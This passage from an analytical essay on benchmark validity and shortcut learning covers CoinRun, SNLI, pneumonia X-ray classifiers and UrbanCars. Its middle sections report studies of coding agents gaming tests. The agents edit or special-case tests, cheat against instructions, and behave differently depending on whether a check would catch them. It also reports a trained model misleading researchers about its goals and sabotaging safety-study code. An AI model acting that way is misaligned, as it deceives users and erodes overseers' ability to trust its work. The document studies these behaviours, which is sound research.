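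Of the 445 papers, 78.2% defined the ability they meant to measure. Researchers dispute 47.8% of those definitions, so only about 41% of the papers gave a widely accepted definition. In 17.1% of the papers, at least some test items were drawn at random from a defined set of possible items, while 12.3% relied entirely on easily obtained data. To compare models, 16.0% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty, and 53.4% offered any evidence that their benchmark measures what it is meant to.

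Only 46 of the papers had two reviewers, and their agreement was moderate (a kappa of 0.52), so small differences between these percentages mean little. The search also missed benchmarks that companies release without submitting them to a conference. The low figure for statistical tests is probably the most reliable, because checking for a test took less interpretation than judging whether a definition was disputed.

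Bean and colleagues recommend that benchmark builders define the ability they want to measure, separate it from other skills the test requires, and choose items that represent the whole task. Builders who reuse old data should explain its limits, and all builders should check whether models were already trained on the test. They should also use statistics, analyse the errors models make, and argue explicitly that the benchmark is valid.

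Bean and colleagues apply this advice to GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems that researchers often use to test reasoning. A wrong answer can come from misreading the story, faulty logic or bad arithmetic, and the score does not distinguish between them. They consider the benchmark generally valid as a measure of grade-school mathematics, but less clearly valid as a measure of logical reasoning. This fits Cronbach and Meehl's argument that researchers validate a principle for making inferences from a test, not the test itself.

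### An attempt to find abilities in patterns of scores

Kearns, who also worked on the review, tried to measure validity from the scores themselves. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, a thesis that appeared online in February 2026, starts from two expectations in psychology. Scores on two tests of the same ability should rise and fall together (convergent validity), and they should be less closely related to scores on tests of other abilities (discriminant validity). Psychologists often check both with a factor model,

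x = Lf + e,

where x is a list of one model's scores, f is a shorter list of hidden abilities, L records how strongly each test depends on each ability, and e is error.

Kearns analyzed the scores of 4,395 language models on 19 groups of multiple-choice puzzles. The average correlation between scores on two groups was 0.64, and in an ordinary factor model a single factor accounted for 72% of the shared variation. Earlier researchers had called a similar factor a general ability. Kearns argues that it mostly reflects model size, which is a design feature rather than an ability.

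The thesis proposes a different model, in which size influences the abilities and each ability affects scores along an S-shaped curve. The three largest factors then accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%, and corresponded roughly to simple listing and parsing, reasoning with some feel for meaning, and keeping track of several steps. A version with the curve but without size gave almost the same shares (41%, 37% and 14%), which suggests that including size did not remove the dominant factor, although Kearns credits it with doing so.

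Kearns also used the factors to predict the best scores on a group of puzzles left out of the analysis. The average squared error was 1.156, compared with 1.473 for the leading rival method, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.64). About 70% of the advantage came from one of the 19 groups. The sample is also less informative than its size suggests if many of the models are closely related. An earlier study of the same public leaderboard went from 3,862 models to 591 after removing redundant ones.

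A more basic limit of the method is that convergent scores show that tests have something in common, but not whether it is an ability or a shortcut. All 19 groups are multiple-choice, so a model that can often eliminate wrong options by their wording could score higher on many of them, and the analysis would count this trick as a shared ability.

### The argument from discovered flaws

Researchers who examine a benchmark often conclude that it was flawed, which is an argument against letting benchmarks define abilities. If ImageNet's labels and metric defined object recognition, a model that scored perfectly would recognise objects perfectly by definition, and Tsipras and colleagues could not have found a mismatch between the benchmark and the ability. Similarly, if SNLI defined natural language inference, researchers could not have used hypothesis-only classifiers to show that it was flawed.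 Researchers do find such flaws, so they must be using some standard other than the benchmark.

A defender of benchmarks can reply that each of these discoveries came from another test. Tsipras and colleagues gave people a new labelling task, and McCoy and colleagues wrote HANS. On this view, a growing set of tests defines the ability, and a flaw in one test is a disagreement with the others. The history of the thermometer seems to fit, because people compared mercury with touch, melting points and the pressure of gases, but never with temperature itself.

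The reply explains how researchers find flaws, but not how they decide which tests belong in the set. Results on a spelling test would also differ from results on ImageNet, and nobody would call that a flaw in ImageNet. Researchers leave the spelling test out because they already have a rough description of object recognition. The reply also has the odd consequence that, if only existing tests define the ability, a model that did well on every NLI test in 2018 understood inference until HANS appeared and then no longer did, even though the model had not changed.

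A growing set also may not define a single ability. D'Amour and colleagues trained 100 BERT models on MNLI as well, and the models' scores on different NLI stress tests were mostly weakly correlated. Strong correlations were less likely among these nearly identical models than in Kearns's sample, which included models of many sizes. Still, a builder who chose among the 100 by one stress test would have learned little about their performance on most of the others.

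The argument from discovered flaws shows that some standard existed before the test, but not that the standard was complete. Everyone already took recognising sunglasses to include sunglasses on a table, so that test revealed a failure. The common meaning never settled whether a model should also recognise heavily pixelated objects, so a researcher who demands this adds a requirement. Cronbach and Meehl allow for both, noting that changing the network of laws redefines the construct. The 2005 dispute over textual inference was about cases of the second kind, so more examples could not end it.

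A practical way to tell the two apart is to ask people who accept the original description, and have not seen any model's results, what the right answer is. The ability was already defined for that case if they agree, but not if they disagree, as they would over the helmet and the uniform.

### What a builder could write down in advance

Bell and Wang observe that developers usually have only a loose idea of the function they want and add informal wishes about which features it should use. The wishes could be explicit. D'Amour and colleagues borrow the word "contract" for a statement of expected behaviour that a stress test can prove false. For a classifier of fish species, it might read as follows:

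- The label names a species of fish in the picture. If there are several species, any of them counts as correct.
- The pictures come from anglers, markets and aquariums. Pictures in which an expert could not identify the fish do not count.
- Cropping out the person must not change the answer. Removing the fish must change it to "no fish".
- The builders will also test the model on 1,000 pictures of fish without people. If its accuracy there is more than five points lower than on ordinary held-out pictures, they will stop saying that it recognises fish species.

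This contract settles in advance whether fingers are a legitimate clue. A model may use them to locate the fish, but it fails if its answer depends on them. The contract does not cover pixelated pictures, so a critic who tests the model on them is proposing a new requirement and should say so. No builder can foresee every case, and D'Amour and colleagues expect some aspect of any complex model to remain underspecified, but a contract can settle a dispute as long as it covers the disputed case.

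Benchmark builders have to define the capability before they see the results. Cronbach and Meehl warn test developers against simply revising the theory after a failed prediction and carrying on, and they require new data for any revision. If builders wait until a model fails on photos of fish without anglers to decide that such photos were never part of the task, they can explain away any result in the same way.

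## Agents that were given the right reward or instruction

A fish classifier never receives the contract that describes what its builders want. Reinforcement learning seems to give a program more of the task definition. An agent (a program that chooses actions) receives a numerical reward for what it does, and an algorithm adjusts the agent to increase that reward. If the builders wrote the right rule for giving rewards, it is harder to say that they left the task undefined, and harder still if the agent is a language model that can read an instruction and explain what it means.

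### A coin that always lay at the end of the level

CoinRun is a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to play it from pixels. The agent earned a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. The layout varied from level to level, so the agent could not succeed by memorising a series of moves. But in every training level the coin lay at the right-hand end, next to a wall.

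The researchers then moved the coin to random places that the agent could reach. The agent still dodged enemies and jumped over obstacles, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its skills in new conditions but uses them for something other than what its builders rewarded.

An agent that ignores the coin will still bump into it fairly often. *CoinRun* (2023) repeated the experiment with 100,000 training levels, and the agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of test levels. A crude program that only ran and jumped to the right got it in 55.50%. The trained agent's small advantage may come from its skill at avoiding monsters and lava. In another replication, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) found in *Goal Misgeneralization* that an agent trained in the same way scored almost the same when the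 coin was invisible.

"Run to the end" describes the behaviour only roughly. Langosco and colleagues' agent had two parts, which learned different unintended rules from the same rewards. One part chose the agent's moves, and the other estimated how much reward was still to come. The estimate was highest near the end wall, whether or not a coin was visible. But when the researchers made the wall permeable, the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there, leaving the place where the estimate was highest.

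### Whether a correct reward is a correct specification

Shah and colleagues conclude from such cases that a correct specification does not guarantee the intended goal. They contrast goal misgeneralization with specification gaming, in which the reward itself encourages behaviour the builders do not want. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) makes the same point about CoinRun, where the agent receives the reward if and only if it collects the coin. An agent that runs past the coin gets no reward, so it fails by the standard the builders set.

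One could reply that the training levels never distinguished getting the coin from running to the end. The game's code contains a rule that covers coins in the middle of a level, but the agent has no access to the code. It receives only the rewards for the levels it plays, and in all of those, running to the end also got it the coin.

The reply seems right, and it means the CoinRun agent is like the network that sorted stars and moons by where they appeared. The labels on those drawings were correct too, and whoever wrote them would also have correctly labelled a star in the wrong corner. A correct reward function doesn't help unless the agent meets situations where the function rewards the intended behaviour but not the shortcut. Both groups of researchers more or less accept this. Langosco and colleagues describe the link between situations and rewards in their levels as underspecified,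 and Shah and colleagues say the same of the feedback in goal misgeneralization generally. The remaining disagreement is largely about whether "specification" means the rule that the builders wrote or the part of it that reached the learner.

When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agent missed it much less often. Shah and colleagues spread the coins over the last fifth of each level, and the agent then found coins anywhere.

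In one maze experiment by Langosco and colleagues, even the intended goal is unclear. They trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then offered it a red line and a yellow gem. It went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials. This is a mistake only if the researchers cared about shape and not colour, and nothing in the training mazes indicated that they did.

The reply fits some cases less well than others. Shah and colleagues built a game in which an agent earns a point for each apple and loses one when a monster catches it. Shields protect it from monsters but earn nothing. They trained one agent on games of 25 steps, which almost always had monsters, and tested it on games of 200 steps. Once the monsters were gone, it kept collecting shields and so collected fewer apples. Shah and colleagues note that its training contained the information needed to tell the two goals apart, since it had earned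 points for apples and never for shields. But shields were nearly always useful in the short games, so overvaluing them barely lowered its score. Agents trained on games of 100 steps did not have the problem.

### When the words settle what the examples leave open

The instruction and the examples in a prompt can imply different rules. Shah and colleagues prompted Gopher, an early large language model, to evaluate expressions such as x + y − 3 by asking the user for each unknown value. The instruction was to give the answer once all the values were known. Ten sample dialogues followed, each with exactly two unknowns.

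Gopher correctly handled expressions with one or three unknowns, but when given 6 + 2, it asked "What's 6?" before answering. The examples fit a rule of always asking at least one question, but the instruction ruled that out. If the instruction is part of the task, the task was well defined and the model got it wrong. However, Gopher may not have understood the instruction well enough. That explanation is much less plausible for the models that now write software.

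### Passing the tests without doing the work

Programmers check code with tests, which are short programs that run the code and compare its output with the expected output. AI developers reward coding agents for passing tests, because a computer can run millions of them without human judgement. But an agent can pass a test without solving the problem, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, it can alter the test or write code that recognises the test's inputs and returns the expected answers.

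METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, studied this behaviour in June 2025 by monitoring the reasoning that models write out before they act. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025*, the models knew that users did not want them to cheat, and they cheated anyway. METR attributes this to a mismatch between the model's goals and the user's (misalignment), not to a misunderstanding. On one task, making a program faster without changing its result, the rate of cheating was almost 100%, according to METR's *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results*. *Quickly assessing reward hacking-like behavior in LLMs* compared five models in similar situations. OpenAI's o3 exploited them by far the most, often after being told not to.

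METR's report also describes failures that involved no cheating. When METR gave an agent some real programming tasks, the agent's code often passed all the tests but very rarely passed a manual review. Tests cover only part of what a program's maintainers want, so an agent can pass them honestly without doing what the maintainers intended.

### Tests that contradict the instructions

It is usually hard to tell from a passed test whether the agent solved the problem. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) avoided this difficulty by making the tests wrong in two existing benchmarks, LiveCodeBench (short programming problems) and SWE-bench (real bug reports from open-source projects). In the one-off version of each task, they changed the expected output of a single test. In the conflicting version, they added a test that contradicts an existing one. They told the agents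 to follow the written specification and to stop and explain if the tests were flawed. An agent that passes all the tests has therefore departed from the specification, and an ideal agent would score 0%.

GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks but 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks. The table gives rates for the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, which no correct program can pass.

| Model | Looser instructions | Strict instructions | Strict instructions and a way to stop |
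|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 66% | 54% | 9% |
| o3 | not given | 49% | 12% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 55% | 50% | much smaller drop |

The conflicting tasks are better evidence of a shortcut than the 76%. A bug report rarely describes fully how a program should behave, so programmers often consult the tests to fill the gaps. An agent that finds one odd expected value might reasonably treat it as part of the specification. That explanation doesn't work when two tests require different results from the same input. Some of the passes may still have come from honest confusion. In one case, Claude Opus 4.1 followed a faulty test and justified its solution as preserving compatibility with older code. Zhong and colleagues could not tell whether it had invented this excuse or misunderstood the task.

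On the short problems, the wording of the instructions greatly affected how often the agents cheated. GPT-5 and o3 both cheated more than 85% of the time with the loosest instructions, which asked the agent to follow the specification and pass all the tests. An agent can't do both when the tests are wrong. But the rates were just as high when the instructions mentioned only the specification and told the agent not to modify the tests. The strictest instructions told the agent to stop if the tests were flawed and not to write code around them. GPT-5's rate then fell to 1%, while o3's was still 33%.

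The results in the last column of the table are also partly due to the task's design. In the main experiment, the instructions told agents to stop if they found a flaw, but the set-up kept returning failed submissions with a request for another attempt. GPT-5 and o3 cheated far less once they could submit a phrase that asked for human help and ended the session, so much of their earlier cheating evidently depended on having no effective way to report the problem. Claude Opus 4.1 had the same option but mostly didn't use it.

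### Newer models

Several of the models have since been replaced, but the behaviour continues. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, gave nine models 20 hard tasks from large open-source projects, in an environment carefully stripped of the finished solutions. Nearly every model still tried to find an existing answer instead of working one out, mostly on the harder tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 was an exception, and Gui judged its one suspicious action to be ordinary engineering for that task. All nine models had the same tools and instructions, so Gui attributes the differences to training and calls the behaviour a shortcut learned in training environments that leaked their answers.

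The case for blaming the task definition is stronger here than in ImpossibleBench. Programmers normally look for an existing fix before writing a new one, and Gui describes no instruction against it. Some of the searches went well beyond what an engineer would do, but others are wrong only if the agent should have known it was being tested.

*Why do models task game* (2026) tested more directly whether such behaviour comes from a misunderstanding. In one experiment, DeepSeek v4 Pro had to write a function that recognises prime numbers, but one of the six tests wrongly expected the function to reject 7. The model typically recognised this as a bug. An honest solution scored five sixths when the score was the share of tests passed, and zero when scoring was all or nothing. The model wrote code to fit the faulty test more often under all-or-nothing scoring, even when the instructions explicitly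 forbade it. The definition of a prime number was equally clear in both versions, so confusion about the function cannot explain the difference.

In another experiment, the same model had to make a dashboard load faster without changing how it looked. The automatic check for changes in appearance was broken. In one run, the model wrote early on that the appearance should stay the same. Later it wrote that the instructions did not explicitly require this, and it submitted a version that looked different. The researchers reran it many times from just before that decision. When they added a notice that the check was working again, the model stopped submitting faulty versions. A notice that the check was still broken had little effect.

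This suggests that the model's behaviour depended on whether it would be caught, which a simple misunderstanding would not explain. But the notice also called the check a requirement, so it may have both clarified the task and increased the risk of detection. The run was also unusual, since the model behaved this way in only 2 of 77 attempts. The experiment shows that a model can state an intention and later justify departing from it, but not how often this happens.

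### Giving permission during training

In November 2025, Anthropic published an experiment on what else a model learns when it learns to exploit tests. According to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*, the researchers gave a model hints about possible exploits and then trained it on real programming tasks. It learned to cheat, but it also began to do things the researchers had not trained it to do. It misled people about its goals, cooperated with imagined criminals, and tried to sabotage the work when the researchers asked it to help with code for their own safety study.

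The researchers then changed only what the training prompts said about cheating. The model misbehaved much less in other situations when the prompts allowed cheating, and more when they strictly forbade it. The Decoder reports that Anthropic uses prompts that allow cheating when training its Claude models, as a precaution against exploits that nobody has noticed.

The method is called inoculation prompting. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, had tested it with a simpler kind of training, in which a model learns to imitate sample answers. They added requests for the unwanted behaviour to the training prompts, for instance asking for code that works only on the given test cases. The models learned less of this behaviour but still learned most of the useful skills.

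One possible explanation for the result is that the prompt changes which rules fit the training data, even when the actions and rewards are the same. Suppose an agent exploits a test and earns a reward. If the prompt allowed this, the episode fits both the rule "do what the prompt allows" and the rule "get the reward, whatever people want". If the prompt forbade it, only the second rule fits, and that rule also allows lying and sabotage.

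On this account, the task definition affects how the behaviour spreads but does not cause the exploits themselves, which the reward encourages in either case. If the builders prohibit an exploit and then reward the agent for using it, they make the task less well defined, because the prompt and the reward contradict each other.

In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) reproduced the main result with Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model. They trained it on 103 programming problems with incorrect tests until it exploited almost all of them, then measured its behaviour in several unrelated scenarios, including one in which it could frame a colleague. Models trained without a prompt that described exploiting the tests as acceptable behaved clearly worse than before training. Models trained with such a prompt scored about the same as models that had never learned to exploit the tests.

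Other tests have been less favourable. Jose and Stastny cite a replication by Golechha and colleagues (2026) that found no measurable benefit. Anthropic notes that longer training weakened the effect in some cases and that it is hard to predict which prompts will work. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common countermeasures can hide the wider misbehaviour, which then returns in certain contexts.

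Jose and Stastny also tried giving the permission in advance, by training the model on about 56,000 artificial documents before training it on the faulty problems. The documents described exploiting tests as a useful way for developers to find weaknesses. The model then gave favourable answers about the practice, even when challenged, but these answers poorly predicted how learning to exploit the tests would affect its behaviour. After that learning, its average misbehaviour score was between 0.37 and 0.55 in four runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models not trained on the documents.

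### Whether a model that can state the intention has an excuse

The argument for calling these shortcuts model failures is that the tasks were not ambiguous. A task is ambiguous if the learner cannot tell the intended rule from the shortcut. Training gave the grass classifier no information that its builders cared about animals, and gave the CoinRun agent none that the coin mattered. A model that writes "the user does not want me to alter the tests" does have the information it needs to tell the intended rule from the shortcut.

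The argument is weak where it infers what guides a model's actions from what the model can say. BERT could tell subjects from objects but failed to use the distinction on HANS. The documents in Jose and Stastny's experiment changed what a model said without changing its behaviour in the corresponding way. A coding agent may likewise be able to describe the user's wishes when asked but not use this ability while it works. METR's evidence is stronger than answers to questions asked afterwards, because some of it comes from reasoning written during the task. However, *Why do models task game* cautions that models also misrepresent their work when their reasoning contains no plan to do so.

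If the instruction was clear and the model could understand it, the cause of the failure lies in the model or its training. This is true even if the model's knowledge had no influence on its action, though the failure is then better described as not applying the instruction than as ignoring it.

Defenders of the model can reply that its training rewarded the test score. Suppose an agent can solve 60% of its training tasks honestly and can pass another 5% only by exploiting the tests. If it cheats on that 5%, it earns the reward on 65% of the tasks instead of 60%. The shortcut is then the best rule by the measure used in training, as the grass rule was for the blurry cows. NIST, the US standards agency, accordingly tells developers to design training tasks carefully, so that models do not settle on unintended solutions that earn a high reward.

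A faulty training reward can explain why an agent cheats, but it does not show that the user's task was ambiguous. The training reward and the user's instruction are separate statements of what the agent should do, often written by different people. An agent that learned from a faulty reward and then ignores a clear instruction has done what its training encouraged, but it has still failed the user. In CoinRun, by contrast, the reward was right but the agent's experience was too narrow.

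The reply is also too strong if it means that the reward alone determines what a model does. GPT-5's cheating rate on the short problems fell from 92% to 1% when the instructions changed but its training did not, so its training had evidently not made it cheat regardless of what people asked. The size of the drop also counts against the simple argument, because GPT-5 could probably have said all along that users want correct code. It had lacked a clear statement of what to do when correct code fails the tests.

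A shortcut can therefore still be blamed on the task definition even when the agent knows the general intention. To rule that out, the instructions also have to say which demand comes first when two conflict, and the agent needs a way to report the conflict without it counting as another failed attempt. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks with both of these in place, GPT-5 still cheated 9% of the time and o3 12%, and ambiguity explains little of that remaining cheating.

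## Who is responsible for the gap

A model and a task definition both result from people's decisions, so blaming either one doesn't identify who should have acted differently. Asking who is at fault also combines three questions: what caused the gap between the intended rule and the learned one, who could have foreseen it, and who could have prevented it with the least effort. The answers often point to different people.

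In SNLI, the workers' habits put the clues into the hypotheses. The workers could hardly have foreseen the consequences, since they had no reason to imagine a model that never sees the caption. The dataset's builders wrote the instructions, so they could have prevented some of the problem with little effort. *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (Bowman and Dahl, 2021) describes a later NLI dataset whose builders improved the data with small changes, such as bonuses for examples that avoid overused words. SNLI's builders had little warning in 2015, but anyone who copied their procedure after 2018 could have read about what went wrong.

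### A pneumonia classifier in three hospital systems

Medical imaging involves more parties, and mistakes matter more. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) tested whether a network trained to find pneumonia on chest X-rays works at other hospitals. They simulated a screening programme with 158,323 existing X-rays from three American hospital systems.

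| | X-rays | Patients | Average age | Labelled as pneumonia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center | 112,120 | 30,805 | 46.9 | 1.2% |
| Mount Sinai Hospital | 42,396 | 12,904 | 63.2 | 34.2% |
| Indiana University network | 3,807 | 3,683 | 49.6 | 1.0% |

They trained one network on NIH X-rays, one on Mount Sinai X-rays and one on both, and used Indiana X-rays only for testing. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a network scores a random X-ray with pneumonia higher than a random one without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect network has an AUC of 1.

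| Training data | NIH test | Mount Sinai test | NIH and Mount Sinai pooled | Indiana test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The networks did significantly worse outside their training hospitals in three of five comparisons. The other two were at Indiana, which had only 39 X-rays showing pneumonia, too few to reveal a moderate drop.

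The highest score in the table, 0.931, is the most misleading. The same network scored only 0.733 and 0.805 when Zech and colleagues tested it on each hospital separately. In the pooled test, it could score higher by recognising the hospital, since pneumonia was almost thirty times as common at Mount Sinai as at NIH. A rule that uses only the hospital, ranking every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one, scores 0.861. It correctly ranks all the pairs in which the X-ray with pneumonia comes from Mount Sinai and the one without comes from NIH, which make up about 73% of the pairs compared in calculating the AUC.

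The difference would matter in a clinic. If a screening programme had to catch at least 95% of pneumonia cases, the network would raise a false alarm on 29% of the X-rays without pneumonia in the pooled test. At Indiana the rate would be 77%, and it would be the same at NIH, which had supplied most of the training data.

Zech and colleagues trained a separate network to identify the hospital each X-ray came from. It was right for 99.95% of NIH X-rays, 99.98% of Mount Sinai's and 95.59% of Indiana's. Heat maps showed that it responded strongly to the metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark the patient's left or right side. But it could also identify the hospital without the token. When the researchers divided each of 100 NIH X-rays into 49 regions, on average about 36 of these were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. Bell and Wang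 use the case to ask which ground for calling a feature spurious applies. They say the pneumonia model itself learned to detect the token, but Zech and colleagues showed this only for the network that identified hospitals.

Their best evidence that the pneumonia networks used such clues is an experiment that varied how common the disease was at each hospital. Every training set drew on 10,000 patients from NIH and 10,000 from Mount Sinai, and 5% of the total had pneumonia. When the two hospitals had the same rate, the network scored 0.739 on new X-rays from them and 0.732 on X-rays from Indiana. When the rates were 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, it scored 0.899 on new X-rays from the two hospitals and 0.641 on those from Indiana. The rise at the training hospitals is clear, but the fall at Indiana is less certain because there were so few cases that the margins of error overlap.

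### What each party knew and could have done

The hospitals' pneumonia rates differed partly because they had different patients. Most of Mount Sinai's X-rays came from portable machines, which staff use for inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, while all of Indiana's came from outpatients. Mount Sinai's labels were also less strict than those of the other two datasets. Zech and colleagues produced them with a program that read the radiologists' reports and counted a report as positive even if it mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility.

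The radiologists were in effect the annotators, but they were writing for other doctors and had no reason to expect that a program would later turn "possible pneumonia" into a label. The technicians who placed the tokens were doing their job properly. Both groups contributed to the gap, but changing how they work for a classifier's sake would be a burdensome remedy.

Whoever pools such data can foresee much of the problem by comparing the hospitals' pneumonia rates. When one rate is 34.2% and another is 1.2%, the hospital will predict the label. Other clues are harder to anticipate. A network could also distinguish X-rays taken in Mount Sinai's inpatient wards from those taken in its emergency department, with no errors on 6,254 test images, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The researchers found only by looking through the images that the two departments used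 machines from different manufacturers and that the emergency department's images had inverted colours. Dataset builders can make this check much easier for others by recording the department and machine for each X-ray.

The model's builders could have scored the hospital-only rule and reported results for each hospital separately, which takes almost no work. Zech and colleagues added that rule only after outside reviewers had read their analysis, so even researchers looking for this problem can miss an easy test. Builders can also equalise pneumonia rates across hospitals in the training data. Clues to the hospital then no longer help the model predict pneumonia, even if nobody has noticed those clues. However, this means discarding many X-rays and doesn't deal with differences between departments.

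A researcher who quoted 0.931 as the network's accuracy at detecting pneumonia would mislead readers about the shortcut, though they would not have caused it. If the builders have published the separate scores, the researcher can avoid this in a few minutes. If not, the researcher can at least report that the score comes from a pooled test at the training hospitals.

A hospital that wants to use the network knows its own patients and machines, and can test the network on its own X-rays first. It needs enough cases for a precise result, however. Indiana had 39, so the margin of error around its 0.815 runs from 0.745 to 0.885.

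Doctors who would use a model can also foresee shortcuts that a test at another hospital would miss. Many NIH patients with a collapsed lung had already been treated with a chest tube. A network that relies on the tube could do well at every hospital and still miss untreated patients in the emergency department. An emergency doctor who knows what the training images contain could predict this failure without testing.

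The people who pooled the data and trained the network were best placed to act on the hospital clues, since they could see the rates and choose the training set. They would have needed to ask the doctors about the chest tubes.

### Whether repairing one shortcut makes another worse

Builders who discover a shortcut can also try to train it away. *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs* (2020) reports that a network learned not to depend on whether the X-rays had passed through the patient from front to back or back to front, and then did better at outside hospitals than a standard network.

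Pictures often contain several shortcuts, though, and suppressing one may increase a model's reliance on the rest. To test this, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) built a dataset called UrbanCars in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*. The model must classify the car in each picture as an urban type, such as a sedan, or a country type, such as a truck. The researchers pasted each car onto a background, such as an alley or a forest road, and added an object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. In the training data, the background and the object each matched the car type 95% of the time, independently of each other. Both matched in 90.25% of pictures, only one matched in 9.5%, and neither matched in 0.25%.

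Some repair methods use labels for the kind of background or object in each training picture. The table gives results for one of these methods, DI, and for Last Layer Ensemble, which Li and colleagues designed. The first column gives results with the groups weighted as in the training data.

| Training | Training mix | Only background misleads | Only object misleads | Both mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
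| Standard | 97.6% | 82.3% | 86.4% | 28.4% |
| DI, backgrounds marked | 94.7% | 96.9% | 67.7% | 69.5% |
| DI, objects marked | 94.2% | 58.1% | 97.0% | 58.4% |
| DI, both marked | 89.0% | 86.8% | 88.0% | 89.4% |
| Last Layer Ensemble | 96.7% | 94.6% | 94.0% | 90.8% |

When only the backgrounds were marked, DI almost eliminated the errors they caused, but accuracy with a misleading object fell by nearly 19 points. The three other methods of this kind also increased reliance on the unmarked shortcut. Just Train Twice uses no marks and looks for exceptions among a first model's errors, but it had a similar problem. When the first model made one pass through the data, the method reduced reliance on the background but increased reliance on the object. With two passes, it did the reverse. Spectral decoupling, one of the altered training losses, reduced reliance on the object but barely changed reliance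 on the background.

Partial repair still had a benefit, which is easy to miss from the name "Whac-A-Mole". When either shortcut was marked, all four methods improved accuracy on pictures where both cues mislead, and DI raised it from about 28% to at least 58%. Whether such a repair is worthwhile depends on which pictures the model will be used on. In the training mix, pictures with one misleading cue are 38 times as common as pictures with two.

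Li and colleagues also found a shortcut in ImageNet. Many of its training pictures of cartons carry a watermark in Chinese characters, often naming a carton factory, but none of the carton pictures in the validation set do. The researchers made a test set called ImageNet-W by laying a transparent watermark over every validation picture. ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, partly because it now labeled many other things as cartons. Across the models they tested, accuracy fell by an average of 10.7 points. In some cases, training on billions of pictures reduced the problem but did not remove it.

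The evidence that repairs backfire is much weaker on ImageNet. Training with watermarked pictures reduced the accuracy lost to the watermark from 25.4 points to 5.8, and barely affected reliance on texture or background. Training with altered textures seemed to make the watermark a stronger clue for cartons, since adding it now raised accuracy on carton pictures by 36 points instead of 30. But the validation set has 50 pictures per class, so the difference is only three pictures. Over all classes, the accuracy lost to the watermark rose by only half a point.

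These results suggest that after repairing one shortcut, it isn't enough to test only for that one. They don't show that builders must repair every shortcut at once, because the watermark repair worked well on its own. The risk that a model will rely on a different shortcut after a repair seems highest when another strong clue is available, as in UrbanCars. It would also be high for the X-rays, where cropping out the token would leave dozens of other regions that identify the hospital.

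Last Layer Ensemble avoided the problem by training a separate final layer for each kind of altered picture and combining the layers' outputs. It doesn't need labels for the shortcuts in each picture, but its builders must know in advance which kinds of shortcut to alter, so someone still has to find them.

### Who owes better data and better tests

Bowman and Dahl make benchmark builders responsible for much of this work. They want benchmarks on which a model cannot approach human scores without the intended skills, and they reject a popular alternative, adversarial filtering, in which builders keep only the examples that an existing model gets wrong. A new model can then score well merely by making different mistakes from the old one, because the filter has removed the examples that would expose its mistakes. The filter can also remove whole kinds of sentence that any competent reader must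 understand, because the old model handled them correctly.

Better tests are expensive. A few thousand examples are enough to detect an improvement in accuracy from 80% to 81%. An improvement from 98% to 98.1% removes the same share of errors, but detecting it takes about a hundred times as many examples. Bowman and Dahl estimate that 500,000 examples with ten labels each would cost over $1 million at $15 an hour. Paying for one careful benchmark may still be the cheapest form of prevention, since everyone who uses it avoids repeating the work.

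They also want to keep testing on the same distribution as the training data, which is how the pneumonia network scored 0.931. They could reply that a test is invalid when the hospital is such a strong clue to the diagnosis, but a builder has to know about the clue before rejecting the test.

Benchmark builders also cannot make other people use their tests. SuperGLUE, a set of language tasks, requires researchers to run a test for gender bias before they can see their other results, but most papers that report the other results leave out the gender bias result.

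Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues (2021), in *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work*, attribute more of the problem to the field's incentives. In 2020 they interviewed 53 people building AI for uses such as health care, farming and conservation in India, the United States and several African countries. Of these, 92% had experienced at least one "data cascade", in which a problem with the data leads to a series of later failures. In one case, models trained on clean images to detect eye disease failed in use because of specks of dust. In another, wildlife patrollers disputed a model's predictions of where poachers would strike, and the developers then learned that most past attacks were missing from their data.

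Interviewees said that work on models led to publications and jobs, while work on data earned little recognition and was hard to get clients to pay for. Some cascades took two or three years to appear. The people who could have fixed the data cheaply at the start therefore had little reason to do so, and may have left the project by the time anyone noticed the harm. Sambasivan and colleagues think these failures are often avoidable. Their evidence only partly supports this, because they recruited interviewees through professional networks, relied on what those interviewees reported, and had no comparison group of projects that had invested more in data. The 92% figure is also not an estimate for AI projects in general.

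Data work of this kind requires knowledge that developers often lack. *Measuring and signing fairness as performance under multiple stakeholder distributions* (Lopez-Paz, Bouchacourt et al., 2022) proposes collecting stress tests from everyone with an interest in a system, including its developers, ethics teams, journalists and the people it affects. In the paper, a stress test is any collection of examples that matters to the person who assembled it, together with a score that the system must reach. It can be a single example if one mistake would be unacceptable. The provider runs the system on all the tests and digitally signs the predictions, so that it cannot later deny them. Some tests stay hidden from the developers, who could otherwise train on them.

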